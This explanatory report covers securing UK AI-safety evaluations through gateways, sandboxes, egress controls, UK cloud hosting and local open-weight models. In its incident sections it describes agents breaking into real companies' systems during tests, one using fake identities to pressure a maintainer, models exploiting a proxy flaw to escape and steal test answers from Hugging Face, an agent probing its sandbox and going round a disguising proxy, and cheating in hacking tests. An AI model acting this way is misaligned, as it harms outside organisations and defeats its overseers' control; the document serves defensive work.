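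A substitute model needs machines that a foreign company can't switch off. In the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI* (2026), Oxford engineer Amro Awad says foreign cloud providers own most of the computing infrastructure on British soil and operate it through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. An open-weight model running in London on machines rented from an American company would have stayed available through all the 2026 episodes, because none of them targeted cloud computing, but an order to the cloud company would cut it off.

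Holding a closed model's weights in Britain would have protected AISI better in June, if Anthropic had agreed to send them beforehand. It would not have helped in September, because a developer that withholds a model would not send its weights either.

During the 18 days of the June order, AISI could still have analysed Fable's earlier answers and checked its scores, provided it had saved the answers on its own systems in the UK. A tester who expects to lose access should therefore run the most important tests first and save every answer as it arrives.

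## Building a network perimeter around tests

Saving every answer helps AISI only if it can also control where the copies go and who reads them. AISI needs a network perimeter to do this, meaning technical controls on what can enter or leave a group of computers. It can't seal the perimeter completely while testing a closed model, because the questions have to reach the developer's servers, but it can restrict traffic to that one route and record everything it sends.

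When the model works as an agent, the perimeter also has to protect other people from the test. An agent runs commands that no human has checked, and in 2026 several agents under test broke into real companies' systems.

### AISI's Engineering Playbook

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published its *Engineering Playbook*, an open guide to the infrastructure behind its tests. The playbook divides this infrastructure into five layers. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which Inspect runs in London and prompts an American model to find a flaw in a small program.

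| Layer | Purpose | In the London test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Run tests that others can repeat and compare | Inspect, with its tasks and scoring |
| Isolate | Contain the test, more tightly when the risk is higher | The sandbox |
| Connect | Audit calls to model providers and control their cost | The model gateway |
| Run | Give researchers a machine, data and computing power | The machine that runs Inspect |
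| Scale | Host the largest open-weight models | Unused, unless AISI runs its own large grader |

AISI wants other organisations to copy the design, and links to the code where it is public. A team can also adopt a single layer, but a team that took only Evaluate would have Inspect without a perimeter. Its researchers might keep the API keys on their own machines and call developers' APIs directly, leaving no central record of what they had sent.

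### From the researcher's machine to the developer

A perimeter starts with separate accounts and networks. A cloud account groups machines, files and permissions, and access to one account doesn't normally give access to another. AISI already keeps its staging platform, a copy for trying out changes, completely independent of the platform its researchers use. It could also separate projects, since someone studying embezzlement doesn't need to open a log about pathogens. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends dividing networks this way, and using firewalls and gateways, to isolate the traffic of AI services.

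AISI may be able to send requests to the developer over a private connection. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell links that carry traffic over their own networks instead of the public internet. AISI could normally use one for a model it bought through its cloud company, but might need the public internet for a model bought directly from the developer. Encryption already protects the prompts in transit, so a private connection adds less secrecy than the name suggests. Its main advantage is that AISI can remove the internet route from the machines, which leaves an agent or a thief with fewer ways out.

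Traffic that leaves the perimeter is called egress. The safest approach is to block all of it and then permit a short list of destinations for each part of the system. The gateway has to reach the developers' APIs. A sandbox might need one site that supplies software packages, and the log store probably needs no outside destination.

A short list of allowed sites can be less strict than it looks, because some filters check only the site name that the software supplies. Anthropic warns that code inside a sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination from these filters. A stronger filter decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it then handles readable copies of everything that passes through, so AISI would have to guard it as closely as the test logs.

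Data can also leave through a permitted site if that site accepts uploads. *Isolation Levels*, the evaluation group METR's account of how it contains its own tests, describes a proxy (an intermediary server) that limits which requests can reach a permitted site.

Model calls go through the gateway, which holds the real API keys and gives each project its own token. If someone steals a token, AISI can cancel it without changing the key that other projects use. The gateway can also enforce a budget. The 100-turn test described earlier costs about $101 without caching, so a faulty script that ran it 1,000 times overnight would cost about $101,000.

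The gateway writes each prompt and reply to a central log. AISI should keep this log in an account where researchers can't change or delete entries, so that someone who takes over a researcher's machine can't erase the evidence. AISI can also use the log to see which questions each developer has received, which it needs to know if it withholds some questions to check for leaks. But the log collects dangerous material from every project in one place, so very few people should be able to read it.

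### One permitted request and one refused request

Suppose the London test has reached its fortieth turn. Inspect sends the next prompt, which includes a file the model requested, to the gateway with the project's token. The gateway checks that the project may use this model and has money left, replaces the token with the real key, logs the prompt and forwards it to the developer. The firewall lets it through because the developer's address is on the gateway's list. The reply returns by the same route, and the gateway logs it too.

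Before the next turn, an engineer switches on the provider's web search tool by mistake. The firewall would still permit the forty-first prompt because its destination is the same. But the search would run on the provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect, and the model might include part of a secret question in a search query.

METR advises testers to treat any such tool as granting network access. Its own gateway, Middleman, can refuse the request and return an error, which appears in the test log. The error names the rejected tool but not the setting that would allow it, because the model under test could receive the error. Middleman also refuses prompts that refer to an image or file by web address, but accepts prompts that contain the image or file itself.

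This protection works only if whoever runs the platform turns it on and the tester chooses METR's "strict" level and restricted credentials for the whole batch of tests. If the tester marks only some tasks as strict, the restriction doesn't apply to any task in the batch, because they all share one token. METR's software prints a warning when this happens.

### Matching the sandbox to the risk

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes, and a sandbox can be strong on one and weak on another. Tooling covers the tools the model may use, such as a command line. Host isolation stops code in the sandbox from taking over the machine it runs on, and network isolation controls which other systems the code can reach.

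Because Inspect runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox doesn't need to contain the gateway token or the marking scheme. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day attack Inspect through the output it sends back, and was considering defences when it released the toolkit in August 2025.

AISI's toolkit supports Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox. METR offers several stronger runtimes, the software layer a sandbox runs on. These runtimes differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.

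| Option | What separates the agent from the machine | Main use or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Docker (AISI) | A container, which normally shares the machine's kernel | Easy to start with |
| Kubernetes (AISI) | Containers, which the system starts and stops as demand changes | Larger and more complex tests |
| Proxmox (AISI) | A virtual machine with its own kernel | High-risk tests |
| gVisor (METR) | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Can't use graphics chips |
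| Nitro Sandbox (METR) | A small virtual machine on Amazon's cloud | Fixed memory and processing power |
| Kata (METR) | A small virtual machine, normally with a filtering proxy outside it | Slow to start programs |

Containers are lightweight and quick, but a flaw in the shared kernel could give an agent control of the whole machine. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark to measure whether agents can break out of containers.

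METR's strict level removes special privileges from the containers, uses a stronger runtime and blocks the internet except for sites the tester names. If the platform can't apply one of these controls, the test doesn't start. At the standard level, which is the default, the task's configuration file can allow access to the whole internet. A tester who downloads a ready-made task may therefore adopt the network settings its author chose without noticing.

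The stricter settings have drawbacks. In METR's measurements, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second under Kata's tightest network setting, compared with about 410 on Kata's open network. None of METR's stronger runtimes can use graphics chips, so any part of a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. To compensate, METR suggests removing internet access, monitoring the agent more closely or requiring human approval of its actions.

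Kata also shuts down a virtual machine that moves more than about 8 gigabytes in or out. That would interrupt the theft of a large model's weights but hardly restrict the theft of text, since more than 10,000 full test conversations of 800 kilobytes each would fit within the limit.

### What an agent can learn from inside

A sandbox can block outside traffic and still reveal who owns it. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI put it in a sandbox on the research platform, blocked all outside access except internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out how and why someone had deployed it.

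OpenClaw identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It also identified the cloud company, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than 1,000 models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). OpenClaw used these names to reconstruct an accurate history of AISI's research themes.

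AISI tried to hide these clues after each round. It added a proxy that gave the agent dummy keys and disguised addresses, but the agent went round the proxy and found AISI's name in another certificate.

The experiment matters for confidentiality because many of AISI's tests let agents use outside services. An agent could include what it had learned in a request to one of these services, either through its own reasoning or because it followed hidden instructions on a web page. AISI's code names for companies and tests would give less protection if a descriptive model name elsewhere on the platform revealed what they were meant to hide. A gateway that listed only the models a project needed would have withheld most of that research history.

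The details a model can see in its test environment also matter for the results. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a test, and a model that does so may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform. Removing more details won't necessarily help because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment is itself a clue.

### AISI's attack on its own platform

In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise in which staff used several advanced models to attack a staging copy of the research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy held no real data, but its weaknesses also existed in the live platform.

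The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and wanted wider permissions, other researchers' data or login credentials. This is sensible because it covers a dishonest employee, a stolen account and perhaps an agent that has escaped from its sandbox.

First, the team gave a coding agent the platform's source code and asked for a security review. This was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". It also took the most staff time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, many of which described problems that were less serious than rated or that nobody could exploit.

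The team also ran a model as an autonomous agent, using a test written in Inspect, and had a security researcher work alongside a model and approve each of its actions. Both approaches found a previously unknown fault in the way the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. One model found the route using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the fault.

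A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic leaving the platform. The staging copy had the same defences as the live platform, so a real attacker could have exploited the same gaps.

The fault was in how AISI had configured the platform and did not depend on which country Amazon kept the machines in. Moving to a British cloud company would not have removed this kind of risk either, because AISI's engineers would have had to rebuild the separation between users on an unfamiliar system and could have made new mistakes.

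### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Three weeks after publishing those results, AISI had to deal with a real incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated company networks, involving seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

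No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that strongly isolated them from its other systems, but it deliberately gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

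#### Misconfigured networks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models got in mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In the most serious case, they obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

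In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case, involving the same testing partner, and revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended.

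OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website and the model broke into the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, so Irregular and Anthropic may be using "scenario" differently.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

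#### A real escape

In OpenAI's most serious incident, two models escaped from a test environment that had no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had outside access only through an internal proxy that fetched software packages for them to install. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, and got them from Hugging Face's live database.

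OpenAI had followed the usual advice to block egress except through one narrow route, but the software that controlled the route was vulnerable. Stricter separation inside the network might have limited the damage, because the models still had to get from the proxy to a machine with internet access. Any package proxy AISI uses needs its own barrier around it and prompt security updates. Updates alone would not have been enough here, because nobody had known about the flaw.

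#### How the testers found out

| Case | Intended internet access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | Open | A traffic alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | None | Reviews of old records in July and August, up to seven months later |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | None | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face | Software packages only | Both companies' security teams noticed unusual activity |

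AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic found its cases only because it had kept the records. It first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed some that had internet access. It later scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Two of the three organisations in its first disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

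Live monitoring would have helped. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. AISI would be safer with monitors that check commands and network traffic as well as reasoning.

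### Why a UK location would not have helped

Hosting the tests in a UK data centre would not have prevented any of the incidents with a published cause. An agent can exploit a network that permits all outgoing traffic, or a flaw in a package proxy, wherever the servers are located.

Faults like these can also undo the benefits of storing data in the UK. An agent with open internet access could copy a test file from a London machine to a server abroad in seconds. AISI's records would still correctly list the original as UK-hosted, so a department that checked only the storage region would not discover the copy.

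### Changes since the incidents

AISI now requires the team to justify internet access for a test. It says it is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its hacking exercises, and that all its other tests already had such controls. In October, AISI reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

The hard part is keeping the tests realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may appear less capable than it is. AISI could copy commonly used tools onto an internal server, which would meet most needs, but it can't predict everything a capable agent might look for.

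A perimeter has to work even when the agent is trying to get round it. Better-behaved models would reduce the danger, but the evidence on newer models is mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

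The developers have started to set their own conditions. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation and monitoring. AISI could therefore lose access to their models if its perimeter is weak.

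## Cloud services hosted in the UK

AISI runs its research platform on machines rented from Amazon. It could instead rent from a US company that keeps a separate cloud for the British government, from a British-owned company, or from another part of government. Any of them could hold the London log, but few offer the closed models AISI most needs to test. Even a model that AISI calls through a British data centre may run on chips in another country.

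### Four kinds of cloud

Most customers of the big American cloud companies use an ordinary region, such as AWS's in London, which is open to any business. Oracle, another American company, also sells a UK Sovereign Cloud with two regions, in London and Newport. These are physically separate from Oracle's other regions and open only to government and defence customers and to third parties the government sponsors. Google sells an air-gapped cloud, which can run with no connection to Google or the internet.

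British-owned companies include Civo, Nscale and Argyll. The government also runs a provider, FCDO Services, which belongs to the Foreign Office. According to FCDO Services' *Secure cloud hosting*, its private cloud holds OFFICIAL and SECRET data on Crown property, and the data never leaves the UK.

| Question | US company's ordinary UK region | US company's separate UK cloud | British-owned cloud | Government-run cloud |
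|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | UK, if the customer chooses it | UK | UK, if the customer chooses it | UK, on Crown property |
| Where does the processing happen? | UK for some AI models, abroad for others | UK | UK | UK |
| Who operates the system? | The company's staff, some perhaps abroad | At Oracle, vetted staff in the UK | The British company, perhaps with a foreign supplier | Vetted government staff |
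| Which states can compel the operator? | UK and US | UK, and probably the US | UK, and the US if the company does enough business there | UK |
| Who can switch the service off? | The company, or a government able to give it orders | The same, but not remotely if the cloud is air-gapped | The company or the UK, and perhaps a foreign supplier | The UK government |

It is debatable whether US law reaches Oracle's UK cloud. Its operators must be British citizens who have lived in the UK for at least five years, are in the country while operating it, and hold the clearance needed for regular work with SECRET material. The control, monitoring and logging systems are also in the UK. An Oracle engineer in Texas therefore shouldn't be able to open a file stored there, which would help Oracle argue that its American parent has no practical control over the data. But a court might instead consider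 whether the parent could order the British staff to fetch the file, which doesn't depend on how they are vetted.

The same parent company could be ordered to stop serving a customer. An air-gapped system is better protected, because nobody outside can shut it down remotely. Google could still stop supplying updates and spare parts, but that would weaken the system over months, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June order.

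In an ordinary region, the developer can also remove its model while everything else keeps running. Anthropic did this during the June order by asking AWS to revoke access to Fable 5, according to InfoQ (2026).

A British-owned cloud provider can still depend on foreign suppliers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Argyll launches UK sovereign AI cloud for regulated firms* that Argyll promises to keep infrastructure, models and operations within UK jurisdiction. Its chips and the software that runs them come from SambaNova, a Californian company. Argyll's chairman, Peter Griffiths, says sovereignty has to be demonstrated and can't come from a label on a contract. By that standard, AISI should ask whether SambaNova's engineers can log in to Argyll's systems.

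Civo's *How to ensure compliance with UK sovereign cloud for public sector* warns that data held by a US-owned company is subject to the CLOUD Act even in London. Its checklist for buyers requires only that a provider's structure and contract "eliminate or minimize" the risk from US law, and "minimize" is more accurate for a British company with customers in the US.

OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) names Nscale as a partner in Stargate UK, a plan to run OpenAI's models on British computing power for uses "where jurisdiction matters". Nscale might own the machines in such a system, but OpenAI would still decide who could use the model.

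FCDO Services depends on foreign software. It lists a partnership with VMware, an American-owned maker of software for dividing up servers, and it hosts Microsoft products. Those suppliers don't need access to the data, but they could stop providing updates. FCDO Services also manages AWS and Microsoft clouds for departments with OFFICIAL data. A department that bought this service would have vetted British staff working on an American company's machines, so the first column's answers about compulsion and switching off would apply.

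### Chips, certificates and prices

| Service | AI hardware or models | Outside checks | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle UK Sovereign Cloud | A generative AI service | Police assessment of the data centres | Same as Oracle's other regions |
| Civo | Nvidia graphics chips | Certificates required for public-sector sales | Not given |
| Argyll | SambaNova chips; open-weight models such as Minimax | Not given | Not given |
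| FCDO Services private cloud | None listed | ISO 27001 for information security, and three other ISO standards | On request |

Independent checks cover only some of the suppliers' claims. A police assessor visited Oracle's data centres, which supports the claim that the buildings are secure. ISO 27001 certification shows that an organisation manages information security through a defined process. Neither check covers whether a foreign court could order the operator to hand over a file, and the evidence for the claims about staff and separation comes mainly from the suppliers themselves.

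Civo expects third-party audits of government systems to become standard from 2026–27, which would give departments better evidence. It argues that shared public clouds make that evidence harder to produce because the customer can't see the physical machines. AWS customers can't see the hardware, but they can get detailed logs of their own activity.

Argyll's chips draw about 10 kilowatts per rack, so they fit into existing data centres without the heavy cooling that graphics chips often need. The company quotes speeds of up to 400 tokens a second. At that rate, a model would write 100,000 tokens in just over four minutes, which is fast enough for most agent tests. FCDO Services is the only one of the four that advertises hosting for SECRET data. It lists no AI chips, however, so AISI would probably have to ask for a custom system to run a large model there.

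### Stored in the UK or processed in the UK

A supplier that stores conversations in the UK may still process them, a step called inference, on chips in another country. OpenAI has let API and business customers store their data in the UK since 24 October 2025. The Ministry of Justice was the first to benefit, under an agreement to give 2,500 employees ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes where data is stored from where it is processed. In July 2026, a ChatGPT customer could choose the UK for storage, but could fix processing only in Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland), the US or the United Arab Emirates. A civil servant's conversation could therefore be stored in the UK but processed in another country. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on data location would count that country as a location of the data too.

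An analyst quoted in *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers* thought most regulated businesses cared mainly about where data was stored. The analyst said that for defence and government bodies, sending data to the US even briefly for processing was still a cross-border data flow. As a government body, AISI is in the second group.

#### Which closed models run in London

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for calling models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways of routing a request. "In-Region" requests stay in the region the customer specifies, "Geo" requests can go to other regions in the same part of the world, and "Global" requests can go to any commercial region that supports the model. At the start of November 2026, the main closed models divided up like this for a customer in London:

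| Strictest routing available from London | Closed models |
|---|---|
| London only | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; Amazon Nova Pro, Lite and Micro |
| London or elsewhere in Europe | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Anywhere AWS supports the model | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Not available from London | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Cyber |

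The strongest models are in the bottom two rows. Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September, and ten weeks later AWS still offered it to London customers only through worldwide routing, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. There is no obvious link between a model's age or size and whether AWS runs it in London. AWS runs Sonnet 5 there but not the newer Sonnet 5.5, and Opus 5.5 but not Opus 5.

Since August, AWS has offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in India with all processing inside the country, spread over regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026)). AWS treats India as its own area for Geo routing but groups Britain with Europe. It has only one UK region, so it couldn't spread requests within the country in the same way. A second UK region, which DSIT in effect asks for in its *Cloud Challenge Book*, would make a British version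 easier to offer.

There is less public evidence about Google and Microsoft. Google introduced UK processing for Gemini 1.5 Flash in October 2024, according to *OpenAI launches data residency in Europe* (2025), but that was several generations before Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says that customers in Europe can choose country-specific deployment through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. AISI would still have to check whether each company offered UK deployment for the model it wanted to test.

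#### Keeping a request in London

A request sent to a model from London can easily be processed elsewhere. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a global customer, headquartered in the US, that wanted its engineers' requests to Claude processed in London. Mantle, AWS's newer connection point for Claude, offered only European or worldwide routing from London, and the European option could send a request to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris.

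The customer solved this with AWS's older connection point. It created a profile (a named route to a model) that pointed only to the copy of Claude in London. It then added a permission rule that rejected any request to another region, in case an engineer chose the wrong setting. Finally, it checked whether every entry in the activity log showed London as the region and whether the same search in all the other regions returned nothing.

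AISI could do the same with its gateway. The checks would catch mistakes by AISI's engineers, which are probably the most common cause of data going to the wrong country. They would be weaker evidence of how AWS itself handles the data, because AWS writes the log.

Keeping requests in a single region may cost a little more. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* gives a 10% premium for doing so on Mantle, but London uses the older connection point, so AISI would need to check the London rate.

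Processing in London would be most useful for grading, which doesn't need the strongest models. AISI could mark answers with Opus 5.5 in London without sending the marking scheme abroad, although it would still be trusting an American cloud company with the scheme.

#### Models before release

AISI does much of its most important work on unreleased models, but AWS's regional list covers only models that customers can buy or apply for. No developer is publicly known to have put an unreleased model in a UK cloud region for AISI to test.

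AWS offers the restricted model Mythos 5 only in northern Virginia, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, also restricted, only in Ohio and in a region reserved for US government work. Pre-release models may be similarly limited. Developers have good reasons to begin with a few sites, since each extra copy of the weights must be guarded and the newest chips are scarce. A developer could agree to a special UK arrangement for AISI, but AISI should assume that an ordinary pre-release test will run wherever the developer already keeps the model.

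### What leaves a UK region

Even when AWS runs a model in London, some data about the test can routinely go abroad. The most sensitive is the text that companies keep to check for abuse. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* says that safety and abuse-monitoring data is stored in the US even for customers who choose another region. AISI wouldn't run its tests through ChatGPT Business, but the example shows that a company can sell regional storage that excludes the data most important to a safety tester.

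AWS doesn't apply Fable 5's data-sharing requirement to Fable 5.1. Instead, AWS itself keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may review them. This suits testers who want to hide their questions from the model's developer, but it may reveal those questions to Amazon, which also develops models. London customers can reach Fable 5.1 only through worldwide routing, so AWS may store its copy of the prompts and answers outside the UK.

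AWS offers better terms for less restricted models. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), it promises that neither its operators nor Anthropic's can ever see customers' prompts and answers. This is a supplier's claim about its own system, and the Fable 5.1 terms show that the promise doesn't cover every model AWS sells.

#### Support and billing

Support staff may work in another country. Civo, which competes with the hyperscalers, says they route support requests through operations centres around the world, and the Ministry of Justice gives a similar warning about administrators abroad. Even if a support engineer cannot open AISI's logs, a researcher might attach one to a support ticket while trying to fix a fault. A rule against attaching test data would prevent most such disclosures.

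Bills show how much AISI used each service and when. AWS can also break down costs by profile, which helps with budgeting but puts the profile's name on the bill. Anyone in the billing department who saw a profile called "pathogen-test-fable" would know what AISI was doing. AISI already uses code names for its pre-release tests, so it could use them for profiles too.

#### Backups and sign-in

Engineers often copy data to a second region so that one failure can't destroy it. Oracle's customers can copy a file from London to Newport, but AWS has only one UK region, so turning on cross-region backup there would send the log abroad. AISI could instead keep its second copy with a British company or on its own disks, which would be cheap for text.

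A cloud company may run one sign-in service for customers in many countries. That service would record researchers' names and when they logged in, and whoever controlled it could lock them out of a test log stored in London. Oracle avoids some of these problems by keeping each customer's account entirely inside its UK cloud.

#### Updates and settings

Software updates mostly bring in foreign code, which matters because it often runs with wide permissions. Some programs also send their makers crash reports, which can contain fragments of the data the program was handling. Refusing updates would leave known security holes open. Staff on an air-gapped system can check each update and carry it in by hand, but the system then runs older software for longer.

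Someone can also create a new way for data to leave by changing a setting. InfoQ reported in June that Mantle recorded its activity under a different name from the rest of Bedrock, so a customer's security software might check the wrong records and miss an engineer turning on data retention for Fable 5. One remedy was to block every retention setting except "none" across the organisation, with exceptions for named accounts. AISI would need such an exception to test a model that requires retention, and could limit that account to questions it was willing to let AWS keep.

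### Encryption keys that only the customer holds

AISI can protect a stored log from its cloud company by encrypting it first and keeping the key. The usual method involves two keys:

1. AISI creates a master key inside a secure device in its own building. The key never leaves the device.
2. AISI's software makes a new data key for each log and encrypts the log with it.
3. The device encrypts the data key with the master key.
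4. AISI uploads the encrypted log together with the encrypted data key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the data key.
5. When a researcher wants to read the log, AISI downloads both files. The device checks the researcher's permission, records the request and decrypts the data key, which then unlocks the log.

With two keys, the device has to handle only a short data key rather than an 800-kilobyte log. AISI can also replace the master key without re-encrypting every log.

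With this arrangement, a cloud company that received an American warrant could hand over the encrypted file, its size and the times when someone had opened it, but not the text. AISI would have to keep the master key safe, because losing it would make every log unreadable. It would still need a second copy of the logs, since encryption doesn't stop a cloud company from closing an account.

Suppliers use similar terms for weaker arrangements. A "customer-managed" key may be stored in the cloud company's own key service, where the customer sets the rules but the company runs the equipment. In another version, the customer keeps the master key elsewhere but the cloud's storage service encrypts the data, so the company's machines briefly handle the readable log each time. Either may be good enough for ordinary OFFICIAL data, but AISI should encrypt a dangerous test log on machines it controls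 before uploading it.

None of this works for a prompt sent to an ordinary model server. The server splits the text into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights. If AISI encrypted its question about the flawed program, the model would receive gibberish and couldn't answer. If AISI also sent the key, the model could answer, but anyone in control of the server could copy the question.

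Anthropic's planned system for keeping monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account has the same limit. On AWS, eligible customers will hold that data under their own encryption keys, which would give AISI much better control of the copy that remains after a test. But the model has to read the prompt before anything is stored, and the monitoring software has to read it too.

Confidential computing can hide a prompt from the machine's operator during processing, but the prompt must still be readable inside the protected part of the machine. AISI can keep prompts from every supplier more simply by running the model server itself, but it needs the model's weights to do so.

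## Running open-weight models on UK machines

If AISI runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can keep the model, Inspect and the grader inside its network, so no question, answer or marking scheme has to leave. In the London test, the 10.1 million tokens that went to an American developer would instead have passed between computers in the same building. But AISI would have been testing a different and probably weaker model.

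### From the download to the first test

Developers usually publish weights on a site such as Hugging Face, together with settings files and sometimes programs. AISI can download these files to a machine outside the test network and record the exact version, since a developer may later put different files under the same name. The site's operator can see which model AISI downloaded but nothing about the test.

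AISI then calculates a hash of each file and compares it with the one the publisher lists. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file does, so a match shows that AISI has the file the publisher released. The model could still be harmful, because someone may have tampered with its training. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred corrupted documents could compromise a model, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Outsiders can rarely look for such documents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data.

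AI Beat reports that Cisco released a free tool in May that compares models' weights and other features to work out whether they share an ancestor. It might expose a model published under a false name, but not a flaw hidden in the original.

*Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), shows how to load and serve a model on the centre's Isambard-AI machine. It uses vLLM, a free program that reads the weights from a local disk, divides them among the AI chips and answers requests through an API. The tutorial's server requires no key and accepts requests from any computer that can reach it, which is acceptable for a tutorial but not for a test about pathogens. If the model needs several machines, a program called Ray coordinates them. BriCS warns that anyone who can connect to Ray can run any code through it, so AISI would have to put both programs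 behind a firewall.

vLLM's API uses the same format as OpenAI's, so connecting Inspect is mostly a matter of giving it a new address. AISI still needs the sandbox, because the model will still ask to run commands. It should also keep the gateway for its records, but the firewall can now block every developer's API.

Other supercomputing centres have built similar systems. *FIRST* (2025) describes one that checks users' identities before they reach the model and can send each request to whichever cluster has spare capacity. AISI would have to restrict this routing, or it might send a secret question to another institution.

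The grader runs the same way and needs much less hardware. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes up about 70 GB and fits on one of Isambard-AI's chips. BriCS used four chips to run 2,560 requests, each with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, in under two and a half minutes. At that speed, AISI could mark thousands of short answers in a few minutes. AISI would have to check separately whether the grader could process a 200,000-token transcript in a single request.

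All this software normally comes from the internet. The tutorial downloads an installer and runs it immediately, then fetches vLLM from public sites. A more careful tester would use an internal mirror, a server that holds approved copies of packages. Staff would download each package elsewhere, check its hash, scan it for known flaws and copy it to the mirror. The mirror should not fetch packages on request, because that would require an internet connection, and OpenAI's models escaped in 2026 through a proxy that had one. The mirror also needs packages built for the right processor. Isambard-AI uses ARM processors, which can't run software compiled for the more common x86 type.

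### What changes on an air-gapped system

Staff have to carry the weights and software into an air-gapped system on disks and carry the results out the same way. Someone must also check each file before it leaves, because the model's answer may be SECRET even if the question was OFFICIAL.

Keeping up with new models is the hardest part. vLLM has a new release about every two weeks, and BriCS warns that a newly published model may need the previous night's version. AISI would have to either rush its checks of very new software or test the model later.

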